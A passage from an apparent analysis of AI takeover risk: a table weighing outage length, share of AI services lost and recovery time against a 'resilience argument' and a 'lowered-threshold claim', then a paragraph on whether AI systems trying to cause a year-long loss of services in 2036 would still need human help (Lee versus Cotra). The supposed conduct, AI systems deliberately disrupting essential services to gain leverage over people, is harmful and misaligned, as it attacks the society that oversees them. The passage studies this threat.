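|---|---|---|---|
| Days | A fifth | Hours, from an unaffected supplier | Resilience argument |
| Days | Nine-tenths | Months | Lowered-threshold claim, unless essential services have a fallback that works at once |
| A year | Half | Weeks | Resilience argument, if people get through the first weeks |
| A year | Nine-tenths | Several years | Lowered-threshold claim, unless AI runs short of human help first |
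| Decades | None suddenly, but dependence keeps growing | Depends on whether people keep their skills and other suppliers | Resilience argument if they do, lowered-threshold claim if they don't |

The date matters most in the case where nine-tenths of AI services are lost for a year. If Lee is right, AI systems that tried to cause such a loss in 2036 would still need tens of millions of people, who could bargain or stop work, whereas if Cotra is right, the systems might not need anyone by then.
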